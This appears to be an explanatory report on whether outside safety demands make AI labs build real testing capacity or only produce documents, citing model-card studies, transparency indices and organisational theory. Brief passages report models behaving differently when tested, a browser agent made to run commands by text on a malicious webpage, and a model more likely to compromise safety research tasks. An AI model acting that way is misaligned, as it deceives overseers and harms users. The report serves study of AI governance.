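# Outside Safety Demands on AI Labs: When They Build Capacity and When They Produce Paperwork

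## What is asked of AI labs, and how capacity differs from paperwork

Governments, funders and the public are making a growing number of safety demands on AI labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI models. They ask labs to test their models for dangerous abilities, manage the risks they find, and report on both. Some of these demands are law. Others are pledges that labs signed at a government's invitation, conditions attached to funding, or public pressure. A lab can respond to nearly all of them in more than one way.

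Suppose a government asks two labs to test their next models for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. One lab hires biologists and engineers, gives them computing time and early access to the model, and has them run trials in which untrained people attempt planning tasks with and without the model's help. The team's head can delay the release. The other lab passes the request to its policy and legal staff, who collect scores from a few public question sets that the engineers had already run, carefully describe the lab's approach to biological risk, and finish a month before the first lab. Both labs have answered the request, and a reader comparing the two documents may well prefer the second lab's.

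The first lab has built capacity, which is the lasting ability to do safety work: skilled staff, compute (processing power for running and testing models), tools, tested methods, and the authority to change a decision. A test team without that authority can do little more than write reports. The second lab has produced paperwork, meaning documents that satisfy a demand without any matching change in what the lab can do or what it decides. Even an accurate, well-organised report is paperwork if the lab can do no more after writing it than before and decides nothing differently.

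A demand is any outside request or requirement that a lab do or show something about safety. Demands vary in speed, which is how soon a lab must comply and how often it must do so again. They also vary in specificity, which is how exactly the drafters state the goal, the means of reaching it, or the evidence that will count as meeting it. Drafters can be exact about one of these and loose about another. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), for example, companies promised to publish thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, with examples and an explanation of how they chose them. The commitments are fairly exact about evidence, but they let each company decide where its thresholds lie.

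### Model cards, frameworks, evaluations and risk reports

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help make a weapon or break into computers. It can be as simple as a set of multiple-choice questions, or it can be an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Anthropic used both kinds of test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's testers ran uplift trials with novices, checked how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public biology benchmark.

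A model card is a document that a lab releases with a model, describing its uses, limits, tests and safeguards. A system card covers the whole deployed product, including parts outside the model, such as filters. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that developers commonly publish the results of their pre-release tests in one or the other.

A lab writes its safety framework before those results come in. The framework is a published policy on which risks the lab tests for, which results trigger action, and what that action is. OpenAI's framework has a threshold called "High" for biology and chemistry. A model reaches it by giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with what they could have done with 2021 tools. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk.

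A risk report gives a lab's overall judgement of the risk its models pose, with reasons. Its writers have to argue from test results and safeguards to a conclusion, which isn't required in a model card.

Of these four things, only the evaluation is work on a model. A lab can write the other three after doing very little evaluation.

### The main demands in date order

- On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) promised security testing before release and public reports on their systems, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).
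- On 21 May 2024 sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit to publish safety frameworks before the next such summit, in France in early 2025, as the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) sets out.
- On 10 July 2025 the EU received the final version of its Code of Practice, a voluntary code through which providers of general-purpose AI models can show that they comply with the AI Act, and which 13 independent experts had developed, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).
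- In January 2026 SB 53 came into force, a Californian law under which large frontier developers must, in the words that METR quotes from it, "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework.
- On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on the most advanced models, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported.

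The two earliest texts set deadlines for documents but not for capacity. The Seoul signatories had about nine months to publish a framework. They also promised to "continually invest" in their ability to assess and reduce risk, and to assign "sufficient resources" to the job, but the UK and Republic of Korea governments set no date or amount for either promise.

The American pledge is similar. Its full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains a good deal about capacity. The companies agreed to develop a detailed regime of red-teaming, which means attacking one's own model to find its faults, and to involve independent experts. They agreed to pay particular attention to weapons, hacking, the use of tools, models that copy themselves, and social harms such as bias. They also agreed to publish a report with every significant release. Anyone can see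 on release day if the report is missing, but hardly anyone outside the company can see whether the red-teaming regime is detailed. A lab short of people would therefore have an obvious reason to do the report first.

### Four tests

Safety work counts as a result of an outside demand only if it would not have happened otherwise. METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and the first company policy appeared that September, eight months before the Seoul pledge. OpenAI adopted its own the same year. A framework from a company that had one before the pledge is therefore not evidence that the pledge worked. Frameworks from companies that had none in May 2024 are better evidence, but METR counted only twelve published frameworks in December 2025, when the pledge had twenty signatories.

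The same difficulty arises with law. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares American state bills on frontier AI and finds that the most demanding bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice passed. Labs will mostly comply with a law that mirrors their existing practice, whether or not it changes anything.

If a lab would do the work without the demand, the work is probably real, since the lab has its own reasons for it, but the demand deserves little credit. If the lab would not, the demand has caused something, and the other tests are needed to settle whether that is capacity or paperwork. Nobody can observe the same lab both with and without a demand, so judgements about what it would have done rest on timing and on comparisons between labs. This evidence is observational and seldom settles cause and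 effect.

Capacity can also be judged by what remains after the lab files its report. A lab that borrows ten engineers for six weeks and then returns them to product work has met its deadline but kept little capacity. It has kept more if the same people are already preparing for the next model, if their test code runs on that model without a rewrite, and if they have a standing share of compute that the product teams cannot take back. When hired evaluators leave, their knowledge leaves with them, but a firm that tests for several labs may build up skill that none of its clients has. Outsiders have little information about what a lab retains. METR identified nine elements that recur across the published frameworks, from capability thresholds to schedules for updating the policy, and none is a head count or a budget.

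Evidence about decisions is easier to find because releases are public, and outsiders can look for cases where a test result changed one. Bengio and colleagues describe how several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. In April 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release because of its skill at finding security vulnerabilities, giving access only to a limited set of vetted organisations. These are about the best signs of capacity that an outsider can hope for, although CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled Anthropic's decision and that another company might have decided otherwise.

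The Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks what labs promise, describes a contrasting case. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. According to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI's reason was that the limit did not apply to a model meant for coding. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on their own, as coding models do.

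A lab may have no example of a changed release because it has not yet built a dangerous model. Failing the release test is therefore weak evidence about a new lab, but stronger evidence about one that has shipped several generations of frontier models.

The last question is whether an outsider could reproduce the finding. Besides the score, the outsider needs to know which version of the model the lab tested, what tools and how many attempts the model had, and how the testers marked the answers. Red-teaming is especially sensitive to such details. Bengio and colleagues note that the team's make-up, its instructions and the number of attack rounds can all significantly influence what it finds. They add that leading labs have internal systems more capable than any the public can use, and that independent researchers lack the resources to train a comparable model from scratch.

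Full openness would be dangerous when an evaluation concerns weapons, and the 2023 White House text calls for companies to disclose dangerous-capability results only as far as they responsibly can. A realistic test is therefore whether a trusted outsider with special access, such as a government institute, could repeat the work. Developers have not always provided the access they promised. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Three of them had yet to do so by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

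### Why outsiders struggle to tell the difference

AI labs publish documents but mostly keep staff lists, compute budgets and the minutes of release meetings private. Researchers have scored model cards and voluntary commitments in some detail, but they work largely from what labs choose to publish.

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, found in its 2025 AI Safety Index that only three of seven firms "report substantive testing" for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks, as quoted by CSIS. This widely cited figure is based on what firms report, so a firm that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing could be grouped with a firm that does not test.

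A document's quality, good or bad, is a poor guide to whether a lab has built capacity. xAI's honesty limit was clearly drafted, with a named test, a number and a consequence, but the release a week later exceeded it.

Google, by contrast, may have done more safety testing than it documented. In February 2026 it shipped an update to the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model that scored 84.6% on a hard reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson first answered that the evaluations of the older model applied, then said in response to a follow-up question that Google had run additional ones. Gallagher doubts that the older evaluations were enough and suspects that the update ran on an entirely new model. There is not enough public information to resolve these questions.

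Outsiders also can't infer a lack of effort from a wrong answer, because the methods are immature and even a lab with real capacity can get a misleading result. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use and behave differently when tested. They also warn that a red team's failure to find problems does not show that the risk is low. Better outside checking would help, but there are not yet any standardised external audits of whether labs follow their frameworks.

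### What paperwork is good for

The documents are still useful. Because twelve companies have published frameworks, METR could compare them. Nine set capability thresholds, eight include conditions for halting development, and only seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests, without which an evaluation can miss what a determined user would find. Customers, journalists and legislators can use this comparison to ask a lab about the gaps in its framework. Writing a framework can also help the lab, because staff who have agreed in advance on what counts as an unacceptable result have less to argue about when one occurs.

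Outsiders can also hold a lab to what it has published. Gallagher could show that Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded xAI's limit only because xAI had written the limit down. The company's first draft, from six months earlier in February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders and contained no limit to exceed. It is hard to say whether outside criticism led to the fuller version, because xAI had promised one anyway.

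Holding labs to what they write also gives them a reason to write less. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to satisfy the law and kept its more detailed voluntary policy out of that document. Gallagher describes the legal document as significantly thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards for them.

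## What studies of model cards and system cards found

Model cards predate all the demands listed above, and no government asked for them. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), most of whom worked at Google, proposed that anyone releasing a trained model should attach a one- or two-page record. They were mainly concerned about software that works worse for some groups of people than for others, such as commercial face recognition, which made more errors on darker-skinned women.

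"Model Cards for Model Reporting" suggested nine sections. Model details identify the developer and version, so that readers can match known bugs to the right model and spot conflicts of interest. Intended use states what the model is for and what it isn't for. The factors section lists the groups and conditions across which performance might vary, and the metrics section explains the choice of measures. Two sections describe the testing and training data. The quantitative analyses give results for each group and for combinations of groups. The last two sections, ethical considerations and caveats, cover the harms the developers considered and the testing that remains to be done.

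A developer could write most of a model card from memory, but the quantitative analyses require running the model on suitable data. When Mitchell and colleagues made a sample card for a smile detector, a much larger share of its "smiling" labels turned out to be wrong for older men than for other groups. Their second sample card covered a classifier of toxic comments, whose first version had performed badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". They suggested that teams might catch such faults earlier if cards became a standard part of each launch. Having to publish a particular number might therefore lead a developer to learn how to measure it.

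The model card proposal set no deadline and did not provide for anyone to check the cards. It let developers adapt the sections and withhold proprietary details. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)", and they doubted that the format could soon be standardised enough to prevent misleading results. They recommended third-party audits to complement the cards.

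### What developers filled in

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, adopted the model card format. By October 2022 it hosted 74,970 models. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) found cards for 32,111 of them, about 43%, and used keywords to detect which sections each card contained. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models |
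|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers usually described how they had trained a model, which they already knew, and left out how well it worked and where it failed. The shares of cards with limitations and evaluation sections were also falling over time. Of the 639 environmental sections, 542 matched text that two model-building tools insert automatically, so those sections are evidence about the tools rather than the developers who used them.

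Liang and colleagues also changed some cards to see what would happen. They picked 42 fairly popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote a detailed card for each, taking about 40 minutes and 600 words. The team uploaded the cards in two batches in November 2022 and compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. As a control they used 92 similar models whose cards they left alone. Their estimate comes from a regression known as difference-in-differences:

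Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂P + β₃(T × P)

Y is a model's weekly downloads relative to its earlier average, T is 1 for a model that received a new card, and P is 1 for the weeks after the upload. β₂ measures the change shared by all the models, and β₃ measures the extra change for those with new cards.

After the second batch of 16 models received better cards, their downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the control group showed no significant change. In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% in the control group, so the estimated effect (β₃) was about zero. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. However, the three weeks after the second upload included the same holiday, and comparison with the control group should have removed much of its influence. The two batches together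 are modest evidence that a better card attracts users.

If it does, developers have a reason to document their models but no added reason to test them, because nobody tested or altered the 42 models, and 40 minutes is too short for a serious evaluation. For the developers, the new cards were only paperwork, though they presumably helped people choosing a model.

Safety text had become common by January 2026. That month, Chae, Kim and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) for *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). Of these models, 498 had cards, 376 had fields specific to safety, and 256 had documentation containing terms related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones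 because the two teams used different samples and keywords.

Much of this text is hard to use. Chae and colleagues report that safety sections often give only a general disclaimer, such as a warning that the model "may generate harmful content", and leave out how anyone tested for the harm, what failures the testers saw, and what kinds of attack defeat the safeguards. A developer could copy such a disclaimer from one card to the next without running the model.

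Chae and colleagues also found almost no relationship between a model's downloads and the number of governance terms in its documentation (R² below 0.01, meaning that popularity explained less than 1% of the variation). This counts against the idea that users reward good cards, although all 500 models were already popular, which makes a relationship harder to detect. Differences between developers were much clearer, with Meta and Google using more safety terms and Alibaba's Qwen team using fewer. Chae and colleagues conclude that documentation depends on each company's own practices rather than on demand. Safety disclosure duties in the AI Act and SB 53 apply mainly to models above a threshold of training compute, so the developers of smaller models decide largely for themselves what to write.

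### Scoring the labs' documents

The leading labs publish far longer documents than most developers on Hugging Face. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compares developers' documentation using a scorecard based on the AI Act's documentation requirements and an earlier transparency index. Two of its eight sections, critical risk and safety evaluation, together carry 45 of the 100 points. For each topic, software searches the public web and three language models vote on whether the information is detailed, merely mentioned or absent. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3.

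xAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta reached about 80%, while most providers fell below 60%. The topics on which models lost most points were deceptive behaviour (148 points in total), hallucinations, which are confident false statements (124), and child safety (116). Each topic is worth four points per model, so the losses are what would result if 37, 31 and 29 of the 50 models respectively had earned nothing for it.

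Grok 3, xAI's flagship model in May 2025, is an example of how the score works. The project's AI Transparency Atlas dashboard lists a percentage for each section, and multiplying that percentage by the section's weight gives the section's points.

| Section | Weight | Grok 3's section score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model details | 15 | 90% | 13.5 |
| Inputs and outputs | 6 | 100% | 6 |
| Model data | 15 | 60% | 9 |
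| Implementation and sustainability | 5 | 40% | 2 |
| Intended use | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Critical risk | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| Safety evaluation | 25 | 64% | 16 |
| Risk mitigations | 4 | 100% | 4 |
| Total | 100 | | 75.5 |

Grok 3 has full marks for critical risk, which covers weapons of mass destruction, hacking, manipulation, child safety and privacy. Another team's study, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gave the same model zero on risks. It gave xAI no credit for any of the five things it looked for: a list of the risks the developer had considered, evaluation results published at release, the code and prompts needed to repeat the evaluation, the names of outsiders who tested the model before release, and the names of contractors who evaluated its risks.

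Timing may explain part of the gap, since Mamirov and colleagues searched later and could count documents that xAI published after the release. The scoring rules probably explain more. The dashboard gives a topic full points if information about it is present and none if it is absent, so a paragraph on hacking can earn as much as a report on a month of trials with professional hackers. The paper's method is stricter because it separates detailed information from a passing mention.

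Presence scores also stop distinguishing between labs near the top of the scale. GPT-5 and Grok 4 both received all 25 points for safety evaluation. But Mamirov and colleagues read recent documents from five labs and judged that OpenAI's GPT-5 document had the most extensive safety sections, including red-teaming by several outside organisations. Red-teaming results are worth one point out of 100. GPT-5 scores lower than Grok 4 overall, 87 to 93.5, because its document has gaps elsewhere, such as in the section on intended use.

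Mamirov and colleagues accept that labs might write their documentation to score well. They expect that comparing labs with each other, and comparing each lab's successive models, will expose selective disclosure. Such comparisons could catch a lab that leaves out a topic, but would be less useful against one that describes a poor test at length.

### A stricter index and a fall in scores

Wan and colleagues apply a stricter standard, scoring each company on 100 indicators and counting a risk evaluation as reproducible only if the company publishes its code and prompts. Of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition, 12 disclosed tests of what their models can do. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) evaluated risks before release and published the results with the model, and only IBM published enough for an outsider to repeat the work. Three companies published evidence on whether their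 safeguards work. Wan and colleagues point out that companies have an incentive to publish good capability results, which help sell a model, but not risks, which might help someone sue its maker.

The index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The drop does not necessarily mean that openness collapsed, because the two editions use mostly different indicators, with 55 new and only nine unchanged. Four companies also joined the index, with scores between 14 and 32. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49.

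However, some of the retreat from disclosure is real. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74% to 30%, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford CRFM, the university centre that runs the index. One company declined because its team was too busy.

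Disclosure scores can change quickly. After Wan and colleagues sent out their first scores, the companies had a week to make an initial response, and many then exchanged emails and met with the team. They clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on about 19 indicators each, and the average score rose by 9.7 points, with AI21 Labs gaining 19. A company can hardly build an evaluation team in that time, so most of the gain must come from companies better describing what they were already doing. A low score may therefore understate a company's work, since some companies had evidently done things they hadn't yet described.

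The ranking is also a poor guide to which companies can test dangerous models. IBM came first with 95, the highest score in the index's history, for a model it estimates cost $10 million to build. The next two, Writer and AI21 Labs, also sell mainly to businesses. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large companies want to avoid a conspicuously low rank but have little to gain from a high one.

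### Agents without cards of their own

Even a good model card can cover too little of the product. An AI agent carries out tasks with limited supervision, such as browsing websites or editing files. Its behaviour depends on the tools, memory and permissions that its developer adds to the model. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) gathered public information on 30 widely used agents and asked the developers to correct it. Nearly all the agents ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

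Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information on third-party testing for 23. Across all the agents, 135 of 240 safety entries were blank. Even so, the documentation for half the agents referred to a safety framework.

In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* (2026), Staufer said that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by focusing on the underlying model. Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, illustrates the problem with this approach. It carries out tasks without pausing for approval, and security researchers found in 2025 that text on a malicious webpage could make it execute commands. Perplexity had published research on defences against this kind of attack, but Staufer and colleagues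 found no published safety evaluation of Comet itself. A card for the underlying model could not have filled this gap, because the weakness arose when the model was given control of a browser.

The business software company HubSpot is a milder case. It reported that an outside firm had tried to break into its agents but gave no methods or results. On a scale that scores only whether a disclosure is present, that statement would earn credit for third-party testing. The testing may well have been competent, but a customer has no way to find out.

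### Whether the test supports the conclusion

None of these scores measures whether a test was good enough to support the lab's conclusion. Suppose a lab reports that its model answered 60% of a set of virology questions correctly and concludes that the risk is low. Besides how to repeat the test, a reader would want to know how experts score on the same questions, whether the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, and what score would have led the lab to a different conclusion. Without those details, an outside virologist could note that the lab mentions biology but could not challenge its reasoning.

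McCaslin and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, with 28 criteria in six categories. They did so because, in their view, published reports often contain too little for third parties to vouch for a test's quality and rigour. They intend the standard partly as a checklist for labs. Its criteria cover how an evaluation is reported, so a lab can't meet them by writing about biological risk in general. The standard also comes with examples of good reporting, which show roughly how much detail is enough. Without them, a lab could satisfy an instruction like "describe your method" in one sentence or in ten pages.

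A lab could still meet every criterion while running a weak test, but readers would be able to see the weakness, and a reporting standard can't do much more than that. The first version also covers only chemistry and biology benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks.

A follow-up study, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), compared three frontier model reports from spring 2025 with the criteria. The developers wrote these reports before the standard existed, so the comparison is a baseline, not a test of compliance. According to the study, several developers already share many details with outside bodies such as national AI safety institutes. A developer whose public report is thin may therefore have disclosed more in private.

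Critics can check a lab's conclusions against its own results if the document is detailed enough. The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, did this for two Anthropic models, comparing their system card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal test software, very large amounts of computing power or settings that customers cannot use.

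The CAISS researchers' more serious criticism is that Anthropic disclosed worse safety results quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. The UK's AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Protection against malicious instructions hidden in text and the handling of self-harm risks had also weakened. A sevenfold rise can start from a very low rate, so the ratio alone doesn't prove the headline wrong, but readers need the results as well as the summary. Simula adds that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 contains comparable declines, and that Anthropic discloses more than its rivals in some respects, including comparisons with competing models.

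The card's length makes framing more important. The original proposal was for one or two pages, but this card runs to 319. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: The System Card* (2026), a regular reviewer of such documents admits to skipping parts. Most readers will presumably skip more and rely on Anthropic's own summary of its results.

CAISS also objected to a safeguard that reduced the models' performance on some advanced tasks without telling the user. Anthropic does not appear to have replied to the analysis, but it had already changed course on this point. After it published the card on 9 June 2026, readers found the passage about the hidden safeguard, which applied to work on developing frontier AI models, and objected loudly. The change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) shows that the company had revised its description of the safeguard by 11 June. In a statement to WIRED, quoted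 by the programmer Simon Willison on his weblog, Anthropic said that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and promised to make the safeguard visible.

The card clearly contributed to a changed decision, and the change took about two days. Anthropic could also reverse this decision quickly. Making a safeguard visible takes far less work than learning to measure a new danger, so the episode is better evidence that disclosure lets outsiders apply pressure than that it builds capacity.

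### What card quality can stand for

A high score on most of these scales is reasonable evidence that a company took care with its documents. Whether it also took care with its models depends on which entries earned the points. A list of risks or a link to a company-wide policy takes little work, but some entries are hard to produce without people who can run tests, such as results for separate groups of users, code that lets outsiders repeat an evaluation, or measurements of how often a safeguard fails. Publishing unfavorable results is also informative. To publish the finding about Mythos 5, Anthropic had to give a capable outside team access to the model and then release a result it probably didn't want.

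Researchers have rarely tried to score capacity directly. The closest attempts are two indicators in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. One covers how a company divides its computing power among the teams building and releasing a model, and the other covers whether it discloses an organisation chart. Only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer disclosed one. Even full disclosure on both indicators would not show how much of the computing power goes to safety work or whether the people doing that work can delay a release.

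Almost all of this evidence is observational. The one study that deliberately changed cards measured downloads, so it doesn't show whether asking for a card leads a lab to test more. To find out, researchers would need figures on a lab's evaluation staff and compute from before a reporting demand and from a year or two later, which the lab could supply on half a page.

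## How speed matters: deadlines and the time it takes to build capacity

Companies can improve their paperwork quickly. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index scores rose after a few rounds of emails. Recruiting biologists, teaching them how a new model works and running a trial with novices takes far longer. A lab facing a short deadline may therefore produce documents when it would have built capacity if given another year. But a lab with two years to comply can spend most of that time on other work.

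There is little direct evidence on AI labs because they rarely say when a safety team started work or how long a test took. Research on governments and companies gives some idea of how organisations build capacity, and two older laws show how industries responded to deadlines they could not meet.

### What overload did to weak governments

Many poor countries have spent decades reforming their courts, schools and tax offices with foreign money and advice, yet their governments have become hardly any better at running them. In *Capability Traps?*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2010) tried to explain how this can go on for so long. Part of their answer is isomorphic mimicry, a term from the sociology of organisations for copying how a working institution looks without doing what it does. An organisation can win support by getting results or by resembling organisations that people already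 trust. If nobody measures results, resembling trusted organisations is easier and less risky.

After its civil war, Mozambique rewrote its budget laws and installed a modern information system for its public finances. It scored higher than every African country except South Africa and Mauritius on an assessment that aid donors had designed. But *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) separated the scores for laws and procedures, which averaged a B, from the scores for practice, which averaged a C. Officials in the ministries complained that nobody had asked them what they needed, and that the new system required management skills they didn't have. Money did move through the government more efficiently after the reform, but the rules had improved more than the practice.

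The other part of the answer is premature load bearing. This means giving an organisation tasks before it can handle them, which weakens the ability it has. Pritchett and his co-authors compare it to driving a heavy truck over the scaffolding of an unfinished bridge.

The process often starts with a funder who wants visible reform within a few years and has a rich country's system in mind. The government agrees because it needs the money. It can pass the laws and publish the plans almost at once, but its officials cannot yet carry them out. The group's later book, *Building State Capability* (2017), describes what follows inside a ministry. A few well-educated staff work with foreign consultants and learn how to satisfy donors. Everyone else deals with the public under rules that don't fit the job, and gradually stops trying to follow them. Beyond some level of stress, the organisation loses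 even the ability it had before the reform, and its failure makes the next reform harder to believe in.

Stress here means the gap between what the rules require of an official and what is in the official's own interest. A high import tariff creates a lot of stress because importers will pay customs officers larger bribes to avoid it. In Kenya and Pakistan, the rate that customs officers collected rose with the official rate until the official rate reached about 60%. Above that, raising the official rate did not increase the rate they collected.

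Construction permits follow a similar pattern. *Building State Capability* groups 63 countries by how long a permit should take under the law. In the group with the lightest rules, the typical legal time was 152 days, and firms reported waiting 58 days on average. In the group with the heaviest rules, the legal time was 381 days, but firms reported waiting only 47. Pritchett (2019), in *The 'big stuck' in state capability and premature load bearing*, gives the example of Sudan, where the legal process took 270 days but 101 of 108 firms had their permit in under 15 days. He reports that in the least capable countries, stricter rules are associated with a larger share of suspiciously fast permits.

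This is a correlation, and the causation could run the other way. Pritchett points out that politicians often benefit from strict rules that they can waive for their friends, so corrupt governments may write stricter rules. The permit data fit premature load bearing but don't establish it.

Pritchett and colleagues argue that targets should stay within the range of what somebody has achieved, though they accept that a government might achieve more by striving for an impossible goal than by meeting a modest one. On one index of government effectiveness, Haiti stood at −1.29 in 2008 and the median developing country at −0.467. The twenty fastest-improving countries gained 0.058 points a year. At that pace Haiti would need about 14 years to reach the median ((1.29 − 0.467) / 0.058), so a plan to get there in five is unrealistic. Their position is close to the "ambitious but achievable" goals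 that Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic favours for AI labs. However, nobody has compiled a comparable record of how long each lab took to go from hiring its first evaluators to running tests that outsiders trust, so legislators have little basis for judging a proposed deadline.

A well-funded lab is far better placed to build capacity than a weak state. Afghanistan's government had about $105 per citizen to spend in 2006, even counting foreign aid. A frontier lab can pay high salaries, choose among strong applicants and buy computing power. It also needs to change the working habits of only hundreds of people, while a national school reform has to reach every teacher. So the kind of outright collapse that Pritchett and colleagues describe is unlikely at such a lab.

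Customs officers and AI evaluators are more alike in their conflicts of interest. A customs officer can earn more by waving goods through, and an evaluator who reports a dangerous result may delay a launch that colleagues have worked on for months. Pritchett and colleagues expect less mimicry in open markets, where competition rewards companies that find better methods. That probably holds for qualities customers can judge, such as how well a model writes code. Competition gives less protection against mimicry in safety testing, because customers can't easily judge how hard a lab looked for dangerous abilities.

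The diversion of skilled staff is the part of the theory that carries over best to AI labs. The people who know enough to build a good evaluation are often the people a lab needs to explain its evaluations to a regulator.

### Why doubling the budget does not halve the time

Money helps a lab build capacity more than it helps a weak state, but spending much more saves only a little time. Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, argued that companies can't buy everything that makes a rival successful, because some assets, such as a reputation for quality or skill in research, are not for sale. A company has to accumulate them. They compare such an asset to the water in a bathtub. A manager can increase spending, the flow from the tap, at once, but the water level takes time to rise.

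Turning the tap up also becomes less effective the further it goes. Dierickx and Cool call this time-compression diseconomies. A student on a one-year business degree may learn less than a student on a two-year degree, even if the school doubles everything except the time. They make the same claim about research. If K(r, t) is the know-how a company gains by spending at rate r for time t, then

K(r, t) > K(2r, t/2)

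With the same total budget, a slower programme produces more than a faster one. Dierickx and Cool cite older studies that found crash research programmes less effective than longer ones, but they collected no data of their own. Crash programmes can still succeed. A company that doubles its spending will usually finish sooner, but not in half the time.

Capacity for AI evaluation is probably hard to build quickly, because a team has to see the results of one round of tests before it can design the next. A trial in which novices spend six weeks on laboratory tasks can't be shortened by adding more novices. *Diseconomies of Time Compression* (Costa, Cool and Dierickx, 2018) lists the length of such cycles among the causes of this difficulty, along with limits on how much an organisation can absorb at once.

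Dierickx and Cool add that companies with a lot of know-how often find it easier to add more. The same deadline is therefore harder for a lab with three evaluators to meet than for a lab with sixty, even if their budgets are equal. Building one asset can also depend on having another. A lab may hire excellent evaluators who then have to wait for computing time or access to the unreleased model.

In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) asked why some companies make better use of outside discoveries than others. They define absorptive capacity as the ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends, and argue that it depends largely on what the company already knows. People learn by connecting new material to old, so programmers who know one language learn a second more effectively than beginners do.

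Cohen and Levinthal considered whether a company could skip this by hiring experts, paying consultants or buying another firm. They thought these options had limited value where the knowledge had to fit with the rest of the company's work, because much of what people need to know is specific to the firm and can be learned only by working there. They cite research that found considerable delays before new technical staff were fully integrated, especially in product and process development.

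Suppose a lab hires ten virologists in a month. They know which steps in handling a virus are difficult, but not how to get the best performance out of a language model, which earlier tests gave misleading results, or whom to call when a result looks bad. Existing staff have to stop building to teach them. If the lab hires outside evaluators instead, it still needs employees who can understand the findings and argue for acting on them.

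Cohen and Levinthal argue that a company needs some absorptive capacity before it can judge the value of having more. This makes deadlines hard to set, because a lab that has never run a serious evaluation is badly placed to say how long it needs and may promise far too much in good faith.

### A worked example

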